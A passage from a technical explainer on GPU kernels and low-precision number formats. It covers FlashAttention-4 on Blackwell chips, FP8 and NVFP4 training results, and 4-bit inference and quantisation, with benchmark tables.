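The additions in HBM arrive in a different order on each run, which slightly changes the floating-point sums, so two identical training runs can produce different results. FlashAttention-4 has an optional mode that enforces a fixed order with locks. This mode reaches up to 75% of the speed of the ordinary single-block kernel in the paper and 85–90% in the blog post.

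### Longest jobs first

With a causal mask, tokens late in the text attend to more keys than early tokens do, so some tiles take much longer than others. The usual order starts at the beginning of the text, so the slowest tiles come last and one SM may still be working after the others have finished.

Suppose two SMs share four tiles that take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of time. If the shortest tiles go first, one SM gets the 1- and 3-unit tiles and the other gets the 2- and 4-unit tiles, so the work ends after 6 units. If the longest go first, both SMs finish after 5 units.

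A strict longest-to-shortest order across all heads would also be slow because each head has its own keys and values, which would push each other out of the L2 cache. FlashAttention-4 groups heads whose data fit in the cache together and goes from longest to shortest within each group. This change is purely in software and also speeds up older chips. On an H200, a Hopper chip, it raised speed by 4–8% for ordinary attention and 7–14% when several query heads share keys and values.

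### Results on the B200

Zadouri and colleagues timed attention in BF16 on texts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. In the forward pass, FlashAttention-4 was 1.1–1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of NVIDIA's cuDNN library and 2.1–2.7 times as fast as a Triton kernel that already used Blackwell's instructions. FlashAttention-4's highest speed was 1,613 trillion operations per second, 71% of the GPU's peak.

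Others have come close to that figure. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, ran a later version of FlashAttention-4 on a B200 and got a best result of 1,583 trillion, 1.9% below the published one. Shah also worked on FlashAttention-4, so this isn't an entirely outside check. Their measurements, in trillions of operations per second with 128 numbers per query, show how much the speed depends on the task:

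| Text length (tokens) | Forward | Forward, causal | Backward | Backward, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,374 | 720 | 823 | 485 |
| 8,192 | 1,549 | 1,382 | 1,330 | 1,161 |
| 32,768 | 1,583 | 1,510 | 1,250 | 1,356 |

For short texts with a causal mask, the kernel reaches only about a third of the peak in the forward pass and a fifth in the backward pass. Each thread block has too few tiles to spread out the time spent starting and finishing, and too little independent work to run during the softmax.

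On 16,384 tokens without a mask, FlashAttention-4 reached 1,566 trillion floating-point operations per second on the B200, about 2.1 times what FlashAttention-3 reached on the H100. The rewritten code therefore achieved most of the 2.25-fold rise in the peak rate, while people who kept the 2023 code got almost none of it.

Most users can benefit from FlashAttention-4's techniques without installing it. Its developers worked with NVIDIA's cuDNN team, which began adding the same techniques in versions 9.13 and 9.14. By early 2026, the latest cuDNN was about as fast as FlashAttention-4. The 1.3-fold advantage was measured against an older version of cuDNN.

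### How much speed was left

Stashuk and colleagues, at Meta and Colfax Research, then made the kernel 7.3% faster on average over 24 test cases.

| | FlashAttention-4 | New kernel | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1,508 | 1,705 | 13.0% |
| Backward | 1,164 | 1,285 | 10.4% |
| Forward, causal | 1,187 | 1,169 | −1.5% |
| Backward, causal | 948 | 1,024 | 8.0% |

Without a causal mask, their kernel subtracts a fixed constant from every score instead of finding the largest one, so it never has to correct the running output. It also computes every exponential with a few fast instructions that build a BF16 number directly, instead of using the exponential unit. In the backward pass, it sends the gradient of Q through shared memory in BF16 instead of FP32. That cuts the shared-memory time per tile from 2,688 cycles to 2,432, just below the 2,560 that the tensor cores need.

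The new kernel is faster but less accurate. Its exponentials are 4–7% too high. Much of that error is common to the whole row and cancels when the kernel divides by the sum, but some remains. Without a mask, the largest relative error against an FP32 reference rose from 0.24% to 0.52% for the output and from 0.24% to 1.5% for the gradient of Q. The scores must also stay within a fixed range, because extreme ones produce invalid results. Stashuk and colleagues tested accuracy on random inputs, one set for each text length, and didn't train a model with the kernel.

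Better scheduling could speed up the unmasked forward pass only slightly. In one profile, the tensor cores were active for about 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing all the idle time would add only 3.7% to the speed. The same kernel's best speed is only 79% of the B200's listed peak. Clock speed probably explains much of the difference, since the listed peak assumes the boost clock. In a separate test with power capped at 750 W instead of 1,000 W, the new kernel averaged about 1,130 trillion operations per second in the forward pass, half the listed peak.

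### Attention in 4-bit formats

The B200's tensor cores run FP4 four times as fast as BF16, but attention in FP4 can be slower than in BF16. *MpFA* (Deng, Fang and Dong, 2026) presents attention kernels for data-centre Blackwell chips, with NVFP4 for QKᵀ and three formats for PV, and compares their speed with that of FlashAttention-4 in BF16 on texts of 64,000 tokens.

| Format for QKᵀ | Format for PV | Speedup if only the tensor cores mattered | Measured speedup |
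|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 | BF16 | 1.60 | 1.11 |
| NVFP4 | FP8 | 2.67 | 1.38 |
| NVFP4 | NVFP4 | 4.00 | 0.87 |

The attention weights, P, are harder to convert to NVFP4 than Q, K and V. Those three can already be in NVFP4 when the kernel starts, but the kernel computes P itself, so during the softmax step it must also find the largest weight in each block of 16, calculate a scale and convert the numbers. Blackwell's NVFP4 instruction reads its inputs only from shared memory, so the kernel must also move P out of tensor memory, and the scales need space in a tensor memory that is already full. In FP8, the tensor cores can read P directly from tensor memory, and one fixed scale works for every weight because no weight exceeds 1.

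The best combination, NVFP4 and FP8, cut the multiplications from 1,024 to 384 cycles per tile, but the time for the whole tile fell only from 1,707 to 1,235 cycles. The softmax path took 595 of those 1,235 cycles, and the exponentials alone took longer than both multiplications.

Hu got further by redesigning the conversion. Rounding to FP4 loses nearly all the accuracy of a precisely computed exponential, so Hu's kernel uses a linear formula to choose which of the format's eight values each score becomes. It stores P and V in MXFP4, whose power-of-two scales take less computation to produce. On a GB200 it ran up to 2.13 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 in BF16, although the timing excluded the conversion of Q, K and V, and the best results came from favourable input shapes. The kernel is for inference without a causal mask. In training, every run he tried with MXFP4 for P and V diverged.

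### Writing kernels in Python

Earlier FlashAttention versions used CUTLASS's C++ building blocks, which are slow to compile. Compiling one FlashAttention-3 kernel takes 55 seconds for the forward pass and 45 for the backward pass. Users typically have to compile hundreds of kernels in advance to cover the variants of attention, which takes hours on a single processor core.

Zadouri and colleagues wrote FlashAttention-4 entirely in CuTe-DSL, which lets programmers write kernels in Python with the same control over threads, memory and instructions as in C++. The compiler translates the code into GPU instructions when the program first needs the kernel. The forward kernel now compiles in 2.5 seconds and the backward kernel in 1.4. This saves programmers time but doesn't make the finished kernels run faster.

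Short compile times made FlashAttention-4 usable for FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for trying out new kinds of attention. A researcher writes a few lines of Python that change the attention scores, for example to penalise distant tokens, and PyTorch generates a kernel. FlexAttention's first version generated Triton code, which on Hopper ran at about 80% of FlashAttention-3's speed at launch but fell to about 60% as FlashAttention-3 improved faster. On Blackwell the gap to the best kernels grew much wider because the Triton code could not give groups of threads separate roles.

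PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* describes a new version that inserts the researcher's code into FlashAttention-4. It was 1.2–3.2 times as fast as the Triton version on work limited by arithmetic:

| Kind of attention | Chip | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and causal | GB200 | 1.6–3.2 | 1.85–2.3 |
| Penalty for distant tokens (ALiBi) | B200 | 1.2–2.1 | 1.9–2.9 |
| Only nearby tokens (sliding window) | B200 | 1.4–2.1 | 1.8–2.2 |
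| Penalty for distant tokens (ALiBi) | H200 | 1.3–1.5 | 1.4–1.7 |
| Only nearby tokens (sliding window) | H200 | 1.5–1.7 | 1.4–1.5 |

The largest speedups over the Triton version are greater on Blackwell than on Hopper. PyTorch's developers also trained Llama 3 70B for 1,000 steps on 64 H100s with the old and new versions, and both runs reached a loss of about 3.7.

Blackwell's schedule limits the new version. Since each thread block handles two tiles of queries, the smallest piece of work the kernel can skip is 256 × 128 instead of 128 × 128. Some changes to the scores also require the backward pass to keep the original scores, which don't fit in tensor memory. The kernel holds them in registers instead, runs out of registers, and slows down noticeably.

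Some kernels needed less work than attention. In *ThunderKittens Now on Blackwells!*, Spector, Singhal and colleagues (2025) found that tensor memory and paired thread blocks fitted fairly well into their existing library, which already described work in tiles. Their matrix multiplication kernels ran at or near the speed of NVIDIA's cuBLAS. Kernels can also be fast without being written in CuTe-DSL. Stashuk and colleagues wrote theirs in TLX, an extension of Triton that lets programmers assign roles to groups of threads.

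### Faster exponentials in Blackwell Ultra and Rubin

NVIDIA has since made the exponential unit faster. From Hopper to Blackwell, the rate for a whole chip had risen only from 4.5 to 5 trillion exponentials per second, according to the hardware news site Wccftech. Blackwell Ultra raised it to 10.7 trillion, according to the cloud company Verda. Rubin raised the rate again for 16-bit numbers. The table applies the formulas above to a 128 × 128 × 128 tile in BF16, assuming that a Rubin SM multiplies BF16 matrices about as fast as a B200 SM.

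| | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentials per SM per cycle | 16 | 16 | 32 | 32 in FP32, 64 in FP16 |
| Cycles for exponentials | 1,024 | 1,024 | 512 | 512 or 256 |
| Cycles for multiplications | 2,048 | 1,024 | 1,024 | about 1,024 |

The tensor cores are the bottleneck again on the B300 and Rubin, as they were on Hopper, so software that avoids the exponential unit loses much of its value there. The new kernel by Stashuk and colleagues was 13% faster than FlashAttention-4 in the unmasked forward pass on the B200, but its average gain in the forward pass on the GB300 was close to zero.

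On Rubin, the matrix multiplications and the exponentials take similar time only while the kernel stays in BF16. Rubin multiplies FP8 matrices 4.4 times as fast as BF16 ones, which would cut the multiplications to about 230 cycles per tile, slightly less than the exponentials need even at the FP16 rate. In FP4, the multiplications would take about 120 cycles. Kernel writers who want Rubin's full speed for attention will therefore be limited by the exponentials, as they are on the B200.

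Engineers moving to Rubin will at least start from working code, since NVIDIA has kept Blackwell's programming model. SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin can run Blackwell kernels from the main libraries, including CUTLASS, whereas engineers moving from Hopper to Blackwell had to rewrite their kernels from scratch. Hopper could also run Ampere's kernels, though far below Hopper's peak performance.

Even if kernels run on Rubin, SemiAnalysis expects that engineers will still have to tune and rewrite them to get close to the chip's peak performance. According to NVIDIA, Rubin's tensor cores can take in twice as much data along the dimension they sum over in matrix multiplication, so a loop that needs four steps on Blackwell needs only two. Together AI, a cloud company, had to add functions to the ThunderKittens library before it could write FP8 and NVFP4 matrix multiplication kernels for Rubin.

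## Training experiments at 16, 8 and 4 bits

A faster kernel helps with training only if the model still learns in the number format that the kernel uses. Researchers usually test a format by training the same model twice, once in that format and once in a longer one, and comparing the losses. The loss gap is the difference as a percentage of the longer format's loss.

### 16 bits: master weights and loss scaling

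*Mixed Precision Training* (Micikevicius, Narang and colleagues at NVIDIA and Baidu, 2017) combined FP16 arithmetic with loss scaling and FP32 master weights, which accumulate updates too small to change an FP16 weight. Later training recipes followed this pattern.

Without loss scaling, a gradient of 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero in FP16. If the program multiplies the loss by 1,024, the gradient becomes 1.024 × 10⁻⁵, which FP16 stores as 1.025 × 10⁻⁵. The program then converts it to FP32 and divides by 1,024, which gives 1.001 × 10⁻⁸, an error of about 0.1%.

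With these two techniques, the image classifier ResNet-50 reached 76.04% accuracy in mixed precision and 75.92% in FP32. A large language model of the time matched its FP32 loss with a scaling constant of 128, but without scaling, its loss shot up after about 300,000 steps and it stopped learning. The constant can't be too large either, because FP16 gradients overflow above 65,504. Later software therefore adjusts it during training, raising it until a gradient overflows, then lowering it and skipping that update.

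BF16 removed the need for this tuning because it can store 10⁻⁸ directly. Training still needed the master copy, since BF16 values are spaced even further apart than FP16 values. Ampere ran both formats at the same speed, and BF16 became the usual baseline for experiments with shorter formats.

### 8 bits: FP8 and DeepSeek-V3

When Micikevicius and colleagues proposed the FP8 formats in 2022, they tested them by simulation, training in a longer format but rounding the inputs of the matrix multiplications to values that FP8 can hold. This shows how rounding affects learning but does not speed up training. Their largest language model, with 175 billion parameters, had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 6.68 with FP8 and 6.65 with BF16, a difference of about 0.2% in loss.

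NVIDIA built FP8 training into Transformer Engine, an open-source library whose layers can replace those of PyTorch. Its original FP8 recipe gave each tensor one scale, based on the largest values from earlier steps to avoid an extra pass through memory. A sudden outlier could therefore saturate.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the first detailed account of a very large FP8 run in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters. Most of its weights sit in many small networks (experts), and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market.

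| Part of the calculation | Format in DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|
| Weights in linear layers | FP8 (E4M3), one scale per 128 × 128 block |
| Activations and gradients in linear layers | FP8 (E4M3), one scale per 128 values |
| Attention scores, embeddings, normalisation, output layer, choice of experts | BF16 or FP32 |
| Running totals | moved to the ordinary FP32 units after every 128 products |
| Master weights and optimiser data | longer formats |

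Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input. The small blocks limit the damage from outliers, so DeepSeek could also use E4M3 for gradients, where Micikevicius and colleagues had recommended E5M2. The method in the fourth row works around Hopper's 22-bit running totals, which caused errors of up to nearly 2% in dot products of 4,096 terms in DeepSeek's tests.

Before the main run, DeepSeek compared FP8 with BF16 on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, training each on roughly a trillion tokens. The difference in loss stayed below 0.25%. DeepSeek did not train a BF16 version of the full model, so the evidence at that scale is that the FP8 run succeeded.

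### What DeepSeek asked of chip makers

In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek asked chip makers for changes that would make these workarounds unnecessary. They wanted chips to keep running totals in true FP32, or at least to let programmers choose the precision. They also wanted tensor cores to apply the scales of small blocks themselves, because on Hopper ordinary threads have to do that work. For data sent between chips, DeepSeek had tried a logarithmic number format that was more accurate than FP8 at the same length, but GPUs converted it too slowly, so the company asked for circuits to do the conversion.

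Blackwell partly meets the second request, since its tensor cores apply block scales for several formats. But DeepSeek's own recipe uses FP32 scales, which Blackwell still has to apply in software, according to *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026), a report from the open-source AI software group LMSYS. To use the hardware scaling, developers have to switch to MXFP8, which stores E4M3 numbers in blocks of 32 with power-of-two scales.

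MXFP8 rounds a tensor differently in the forward and backward passes, a mismatch that DeepSeek's square weight blocks avoided. Transformer Engine therefore makes two FP8 copies of each tensor from the original, one for each pass. This takes more memory than converting one copy into the other, but it avoids rounding the same numbers twice.

### NVIDIA's 4-bit recipe

Training a linear layer takes one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one for the gradient of the layer's input and one for the gradient of its weights. The recipe in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* converts the inputs of all three to NVFP4 and produces the results in BF16 or FP32. NVIDIA's models diverged early in training with rounding to the nearest value and no other measures.

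The most important measure was to keep some layers in a longer format. In tests on a 1.2-billion-parameter transformer, training was stable when the last four blocks of layers stayed in BF16, but not when the first four did. The final layers had the largest rounding errors in their weight gradients. For bigger models, NVIDIA recommends keeping about 15% of the network in a longer format, mostly in the final layers. Attention, embeddings, normalisation, master weights and optimiser data also stay in BF16 or FP32.

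Two-dimensional scaling gives every 16 × 16 block of weights a single scale, so each weight rounds to the same value in the forward and backward passes. Suppose that, with ordinary NVFP4 blocks, a weight of 0.14 has a largest row neighbour of 0.6 and a largest column neighbour of 6. The forward pass rounds it to 0.15, as in the earlier rounding example, and the backward pass rounds it to 0. The gradient is then computed with slightly different weights from those that made the prediction. With a shared scale, an outlier affects 256 weights instead of 16, but the 1.2-billion-parameter model still reached a lower loss.

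NVIDIA applies the Hadamard rotation only to the inputs of the weight-gradient multiplication. Rotating the weights would bring back the mismatch between the two passes, and rotating the inputs of the other two multiplications raised the loss of the small model. NVIDIA uses stochastic rounding only for gradients. When it also used stochastic rounding for activations or weights, the small model diverged, probably because the extra noise outweighed the reduction in bias.

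To check these choices on a larger model, NVIDIA took a 12-billion-parameter model that it had trained on 3.4 trillion tokens in NVFP4, removed one measure at a time and continued training. Each removal made the loss worse. The recipe was also cautious, since the model remained stable with only its last four blocks in BF16 instead of ten blocks at both ends.

### The 12-billion-parameter run

NVIDIA trained this model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and again in FP8. The model is a hybrid that replaces most attention layers with Mamba layers, which read text in order and carry forward a fixed-size summary. The loss gap between the two runs stayed below 1% for most of training and rose to slightly above 1.5% near the end, when NVIDIA lowered the learning rate (the factor that turns a gradient into a weight change).

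| Test | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 59.93 | 57.43 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 59.11 | 55.91 |

The near-identical MMLU-Pro scores are partly luck. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, researchers at NVIDIA, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Red Hat ran the same NVFP4 training recipe three times on a trillion tokens. MMLU-Pro scores differed between runs by about 6% for one model and 10% for another, while losses differed by less than 0.1%, so loss is a much more sensitive test.

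Closing a small gap in training loss can take many more tokens. When NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, the gap to BF16 was about 1.5% for NVFP4 and 2.5% for MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. If closing the remaining 1.5 points took extra tokens at the same rate per point, NVFP4 would need nearly 60% more tokens to match BF16, which could cancel the time it saves.

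Switching to BF16 late in training is a remedy that takes less compute. The 12-billion-parameter model caught up with the FP8 version when NVIDIA switched it after 8.2 trillion tokens, shortly after the learning rate began to fall. Switching only the forward pass, which moved about 6% of the run's computation to BF16, cut the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%.

The baseline was already in FP8, with DeepSeek's block sizes, so the comparison doesn't include any loss from moving to 8 bits. The run also didn't measure speed. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), a later NVIDIA white paper, the earlier work simulated NVFP4 by rounding numbers and converting them back.

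### NVFP4 at 120 and 550 billion parameters

NVIDIA has since trained two much larger models with real NVFP4 kernels. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter mixture of experts trained on 25 trillion tokens. The attention layers, the last 15% of the network and several smaller parts stayed in BF16. The output step of each Mamba layer used MXFP8, because NVFP4 had rounded many of its values to zero in smaller models, up to 40% in one of them.

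Even so, 7% of the parameters had gradients of exactly zero by the end of the run. To find out why, NVIDIA trained its 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano on a trillion tokens in both NVFP4 and BF16. NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16, and the number returned to normal after a switch to BF16. The BF16 run also had many gradients below 10⁻¹², which NVFP4 rounds to zero. The BF16 model reached a similar number of zeros after 10 trillion tokens, so 4-bit training seems to speed up something that also happens in BF16.

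NVIDIA also tested whether Super would benefit from a late switch to MXFP8. It switched a copy after 19 trillion tokens and trained it on 1.6 trillion more. The loss improved, but the benchmark scores did not, so the final model used NVFP4 throughout.

The 550-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) diverged twice during training. The first divergence, after about 8 trillion tokens, happened because NVIDIA had begun summing the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32 to save time. Two auxiliary parts of the model, which learn to predict tokens further ahead, each contribute to that layer's gradient with a weight of 0.05. Adding a number smaller than roughly 0.2–0.4% of a BF16 total leaves the total unchanged, so the auxiliary parts' contributions were largely lost. Training stabilised after NVIDIA went back to an earlier saved version and restored FP32.

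NVIDIA never found the cause of the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens. Lowering the learning rate from 15 trillion tokens prevented it, and the company cut the planned run to 20 trillion. Changing every tensor to BF16 did not help. This suggests that NVFP4 was not the immediate cause, but the BF16 version started from weights trained in NVFP4, which may already have been damaged.

The same limitation affects the loss gap NVIDIA reports for Ultra, which averaged below 0.4%. NVIDIA measured it by copying the model at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and training the copies in BF16 for another 74 billion tokens. Earlier experiments had shown that switching to BF16 recovers most of the lost accuracy, but a model trained in BF16 from the start could have reached a different loss. Training a second model of this size for comparison would be very expensive, and NVIDIA didn't do so for Super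 either.

NVIDIA also sells the chips that these results promote, and its largest experiments all used one model family with few attention layers. Results from ordinary transformers and from other companies are therefore especially useful.

### Rival recipes

Many proposals keep NVIDIA's overall design and change how it rounds or scales. *Quartet II* (2026) replaces stochastic rounding with MS-EDEN, which rotates the gradients at random, rounds them to the nearest value and corrects the scale of each block. The result is still correct on average but less noisy. Four Over Six chooses whether to map each block's largest value to 6 or 4. For a block with the values 6 and 5, the usual scale of 1 rounds the 5 to 4 or 6, an error of 1. A scale of 1.5 turns the 6 into 4 and the 5 into 3.33, which rounds to 3 and converts back to 4.5, an error of 0.5.

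*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* combines the two methods and also applies larger Hadamard rotations to both backward multiplications. When the 30-billion-parameter Nano was trained on a trillion tokens, the combination narrowed its loss gap with BF16 by 0.36 percentage points, to about 0.8%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the gap shrank by 0.24 points, to about 1.2%. These gains are well above the variation between identical runs, but most benchmark scores changed too little to tell the recipes apart.

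The same study tested a recipe that put every layer in NVFP4. A close variant had worked on small models over short runs, but the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after about 300 billion tokens. Rankings of recipes also took more than 150 billion tokens to settle, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. Short experiments can therefore reveal a recipe that fails badly but can't identify the best one.

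This makes many outside results hard to interpret. *TetraJet-v2* (2025) puts all linear layers in NVFP4, but its tests used ordinary transformers of 70 to 370 million parameters and at most 212 billion tokens. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) used models of up to 7 billion parameters and reduced the gap from 0.94% to 0.59% with a modified recipe. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) changes the block scales to an unsigned 8-bit format, which can use the sign bit for a wider range because the scales are always positive. The paper's partial reproduction of NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter experiment covered 189 billion tokens, less than the 300 billion after which the model in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* diverged.

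A longer run contradicts the rule about the last layers. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model whose first and last layers ran in NVFP4 for 4.5 trillion tokens, before the run continued in BF16. The model's normalised design controls the size of its weights and activations, which may make 4-bit training easier. Its developers also used NVIDIA's recipe and training data, so the run is only partly an independent test.

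Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* (November 2026) describes a recipe that another AI company used for a production model, Inkling 2 Small. The forward pass uses NVFP4 in the expert layers, while the backward pass uses MXFP8 with stochastic rounding. Thinking Machines Lab reasons that random errors in the backward pass average out over the tokens in a batch, but a consistent bias can build up over layers and steps. It therefore gives up some of the possible speedup for more accurate gradients.

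### Measured speedups

According to the specifications, NVFP4 is twice as fast as FP8 on the GB200 and three times as fast on the GB300. In *Train Models Faster with JAX and MaxText Using NVFP4 on NVIDIA Blackwell*, NVIDIA timed complete training steps of two Llama models, on 4 GPUs for the smaller model and 128 for the larger. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second for each GPU.

| Model | Chip | FP8 | NVFP4 | Speedup | Ratio of peak rates |
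|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | GB200 | 1,497 | 2,017 | 1.35 | 2 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | GB300 | 1,759 | 2,301 | 1.31 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | GB200 | 1,557 | 2,241 | 1.44 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | GB300 | 2,103 | 3,633 | 1.73 | 3 |

The main reason for the shortfall is that only some of the work moves to NVFP4. In this test NVIDIA converted the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the arithmetic, and left attention in longer formats. Communication between GPUs, the optimiser and normalisation also take as long as before. If the converted part takes up a share f of the original step and becomes r times as fast, the speedup is:

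speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/r)

For the 405-billion-parameter model, the GB200 result implies that f is 61% and the GB300 result implies 63%, so the formula seems to describe this model well. At these values, even infinitely fast 4-bit multiplication would speed up the FP8 step only about 2.6 times. The formula fits the smaller model less well, giving 52% and 35%. NVIDIA attributes the larger model's better speedup to its heavier matrix work, which outweighs communication between GPUs.

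The published speedups may also have been measured without part of the recipe. NVIDIA's example script for the benchmark turns off the Hadamard rotation, which helped keep the loss down in NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA compared losses only for the 8-billion-parameter model, over 10,000 steps, which is too few to show late divergence. NVFP4's loss was 0.026 higher in that test, with losses around 3.9.

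*NVFP4 Trains with Precision of 16-Bit and Speed and Efficiency of 4-Bit*, NVIDIA's announcement of the recipe, gives a much larger figure, a sevenfold speedup of Blackwell Ultra over Hopper. The figure is for matrix multiplication alone, and it compares NVFP4 on the new chip with FP8 on the old one.

Other groups have measured the speedup of FP4 over BF16. On the B200 and GB200, the peak FP4 rate is four times the peak BF16 rate. *Quartet II* reports speedups for whole training steps on models of 3.3 to 11 billion parameters, and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* compares different kernels on the same chip.

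| Work | Chip | 4-bit method | Speedup over BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quartet II* | B200 | NVFP4 | 1.48 (smallest model) to 1.68 (largest) |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | GB200 | NVFP4 in Transformer Engine | 1.47 |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | GB200 | MXFP4 with custom kernels | 2.01 |

The last two rows show that speed depends heavily on the kernels that scale, rotate and convert the numbers around the multiplication. The custom MXFP4 kernels were 1.37 times as fast as Transformer Engine's NVFP4 kernels. NVIDIA found that MXFP4 needs 36% more tokens, which would cancel almost all of that advantage if it also applied to this recipe.

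The extra steps that protect accuracy also slow training. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* reports that training on a GB200 was 21% faster without the Hadamard rotation and the BF16 blocks at the ends of the network. *Dory1.0-4B* reports a speedup of only about 20% over BF16 with NVIDIA's standard software.

Thinking Machines Lab gained 8% in pretraining on GB300s, compared with using MXFP8 throughout. The forward pass accounts for only one of the three matrix multiplications, so making that one three times as fast would speed up the training step by just 29%, even if the three multiplications took up the whole step.

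### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Results from pretraining experiments may not hold at this stage. LMSYS argues that pretraining gives strong, steady gradients, whereas the useful updates in reinforcement learning are small and noisy, so rounding errors can drown them out.

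Writing answers (sampling) and training usually run in different programs. If the two programs round the weights differently, the model learns from answers that a slightly different model wrote. LMSYS therefore made its serving and training software produce exactly the same 4-bit and 8-bit values.

NVFP4's scale for a whole tensor also causes problems, because an outlier in one token changes the scale for all the others. A token's rounded value therefore depends on which texts share its batch, and a later token can even affect an earlier one. LMSYS gives each token its own FP32 scale instead.

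The group tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, using four B200s to write answers to mathematics problems and four to train. It compared BF16 with three MXFP8 recipes and two NVFP4 recipes. Both NVFP4 recipes kept the backward pass and the last 15% of layers in BF16. All six runs had nearly the same rewards over time. This supports 4-bit sampling and forward passes on one small task, but it doesn't test 4-bit gradients. One NVFP4 recipe had occasional gradient spikes, which the other reduced but did not eliminate.

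Both short formats made sampling faster, but training steps were slower in NVFP4 than in BF16. LMSYS attributes this to its software, which applied the per-token scales in a separate PyTorch operation. *miniTE* (2026) reports a similar result for reinforcement learning updates, where standard NVFP4 ran at about 0.95 times the speed of BF16 and custom kernels ran at up to 1.39 times that speed.

Slow training steps matter less in reinforcement learning because much of the time goes into sampling. Thinking Machines Lab's recipe sped up reinforcement learning by 20%, more than twice its gain in pretraining. Sampling is inference, so there are no gradients for low precision to degrade. It is also often limited by memory speed, so weights stored in fewer bits help it directly.

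## Inference experiments with 8-bit and 4-bit models

Inference moved to short formats years before training did. Google ran models in INT8 by about 2015, nine years before DeepSeek published its FP8 training run. Rounding during training can erase or bias tiny weight changes. A finished model's weights stay fixed, so engineers can round them once, take time to choose the scales, and test the result before anyone uses it.

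### The memory limit on generation

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every weight that the token passes through. Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, a survey of quantisation methods, therefore treats the number of bytes read as the main influence on both the speed and the energy of generation. For a single user, the upper limit is:

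tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

One example is gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, running on an H100 whose memory delivers 3.3 terabytes per second. The model is a mixture of experts with 20.9 billion parameters, and each token uses 3.61 billion of them, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Format of the weights | Gigabytes read per token | Upper limit (tokens per second) |
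|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7.22 | 457 |
| FP8 | 3.61 | 914 |
| MXFP4 throughout | 1.92 | 1,720 |
| MXFP4 for the experts, BF16 for the rest | 3.71 | 890 |

At two operations per weight, a token needs 7.2 billion operations, which the H100's tensor cores could do 137,000 times a second in FP16. Arithmetic is therefore far from the limit, and faster tensor cores would not help this user. Halving the bits per weight doubles the maximum speed.

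The last row is the version OpenAI released. The experts hold 91% of the weights, so storing only the experts in MXFP4 cuts the file from about 42 gigabytes to 14. But each token uses just 2.4 billion of the 19.1 billion expert weights. It also uses all the attention weights and the output layer, which are still in 16 bits. The bytes read per token therefore fall by only about half, and the speed limit is no better than with FP8 throughout.

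When memory is the bottleneck, measured speedups are roughly proportional to the reduction in bits per weight. *The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2022) cites kernels that ran a 175-billion-parameter model up to 4.46 times as fast with 3-bit weights as with 16-bit weights, which are 5.33 times as large. The paper estimates that memory alone limits speed for batches of fewer than about 60 inputs on the RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, and fewer than 200 on its successor.

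Arithmetic speed starts to matter with larger batches and while the model reads a prompt. Tensor cores multiply in FP4 only when both inputs are in FP4, so the activations need a short format as well as the weights. Combining 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations reduces memory traffic but doesn't speed up the arithmetic.

Long texts also add to the load on memory. The engine stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recalculating them, and attention reads them back for every new token.

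### Quantising a finished model

Post-training quantisation converts a model without training it further. Its main difficulty is the outliers in the activations, and most methods rearrange the numbers before rounding them. SmoothQuant, a method from 2022 that is still in use, works on channels, the columns of the activation matrix:

1. Run some sample texts through the model and record the largest activation in each channel.
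2. For each channel, calculate s = √(largest activation / largest weight).
3. Divide the channel's activations by s and multiply the matching weights by s, which leaves the product unchanged.
4. Round the new weights to 4 bits and save them.
5. During inference, scale the activations, round them block by block and multiply.

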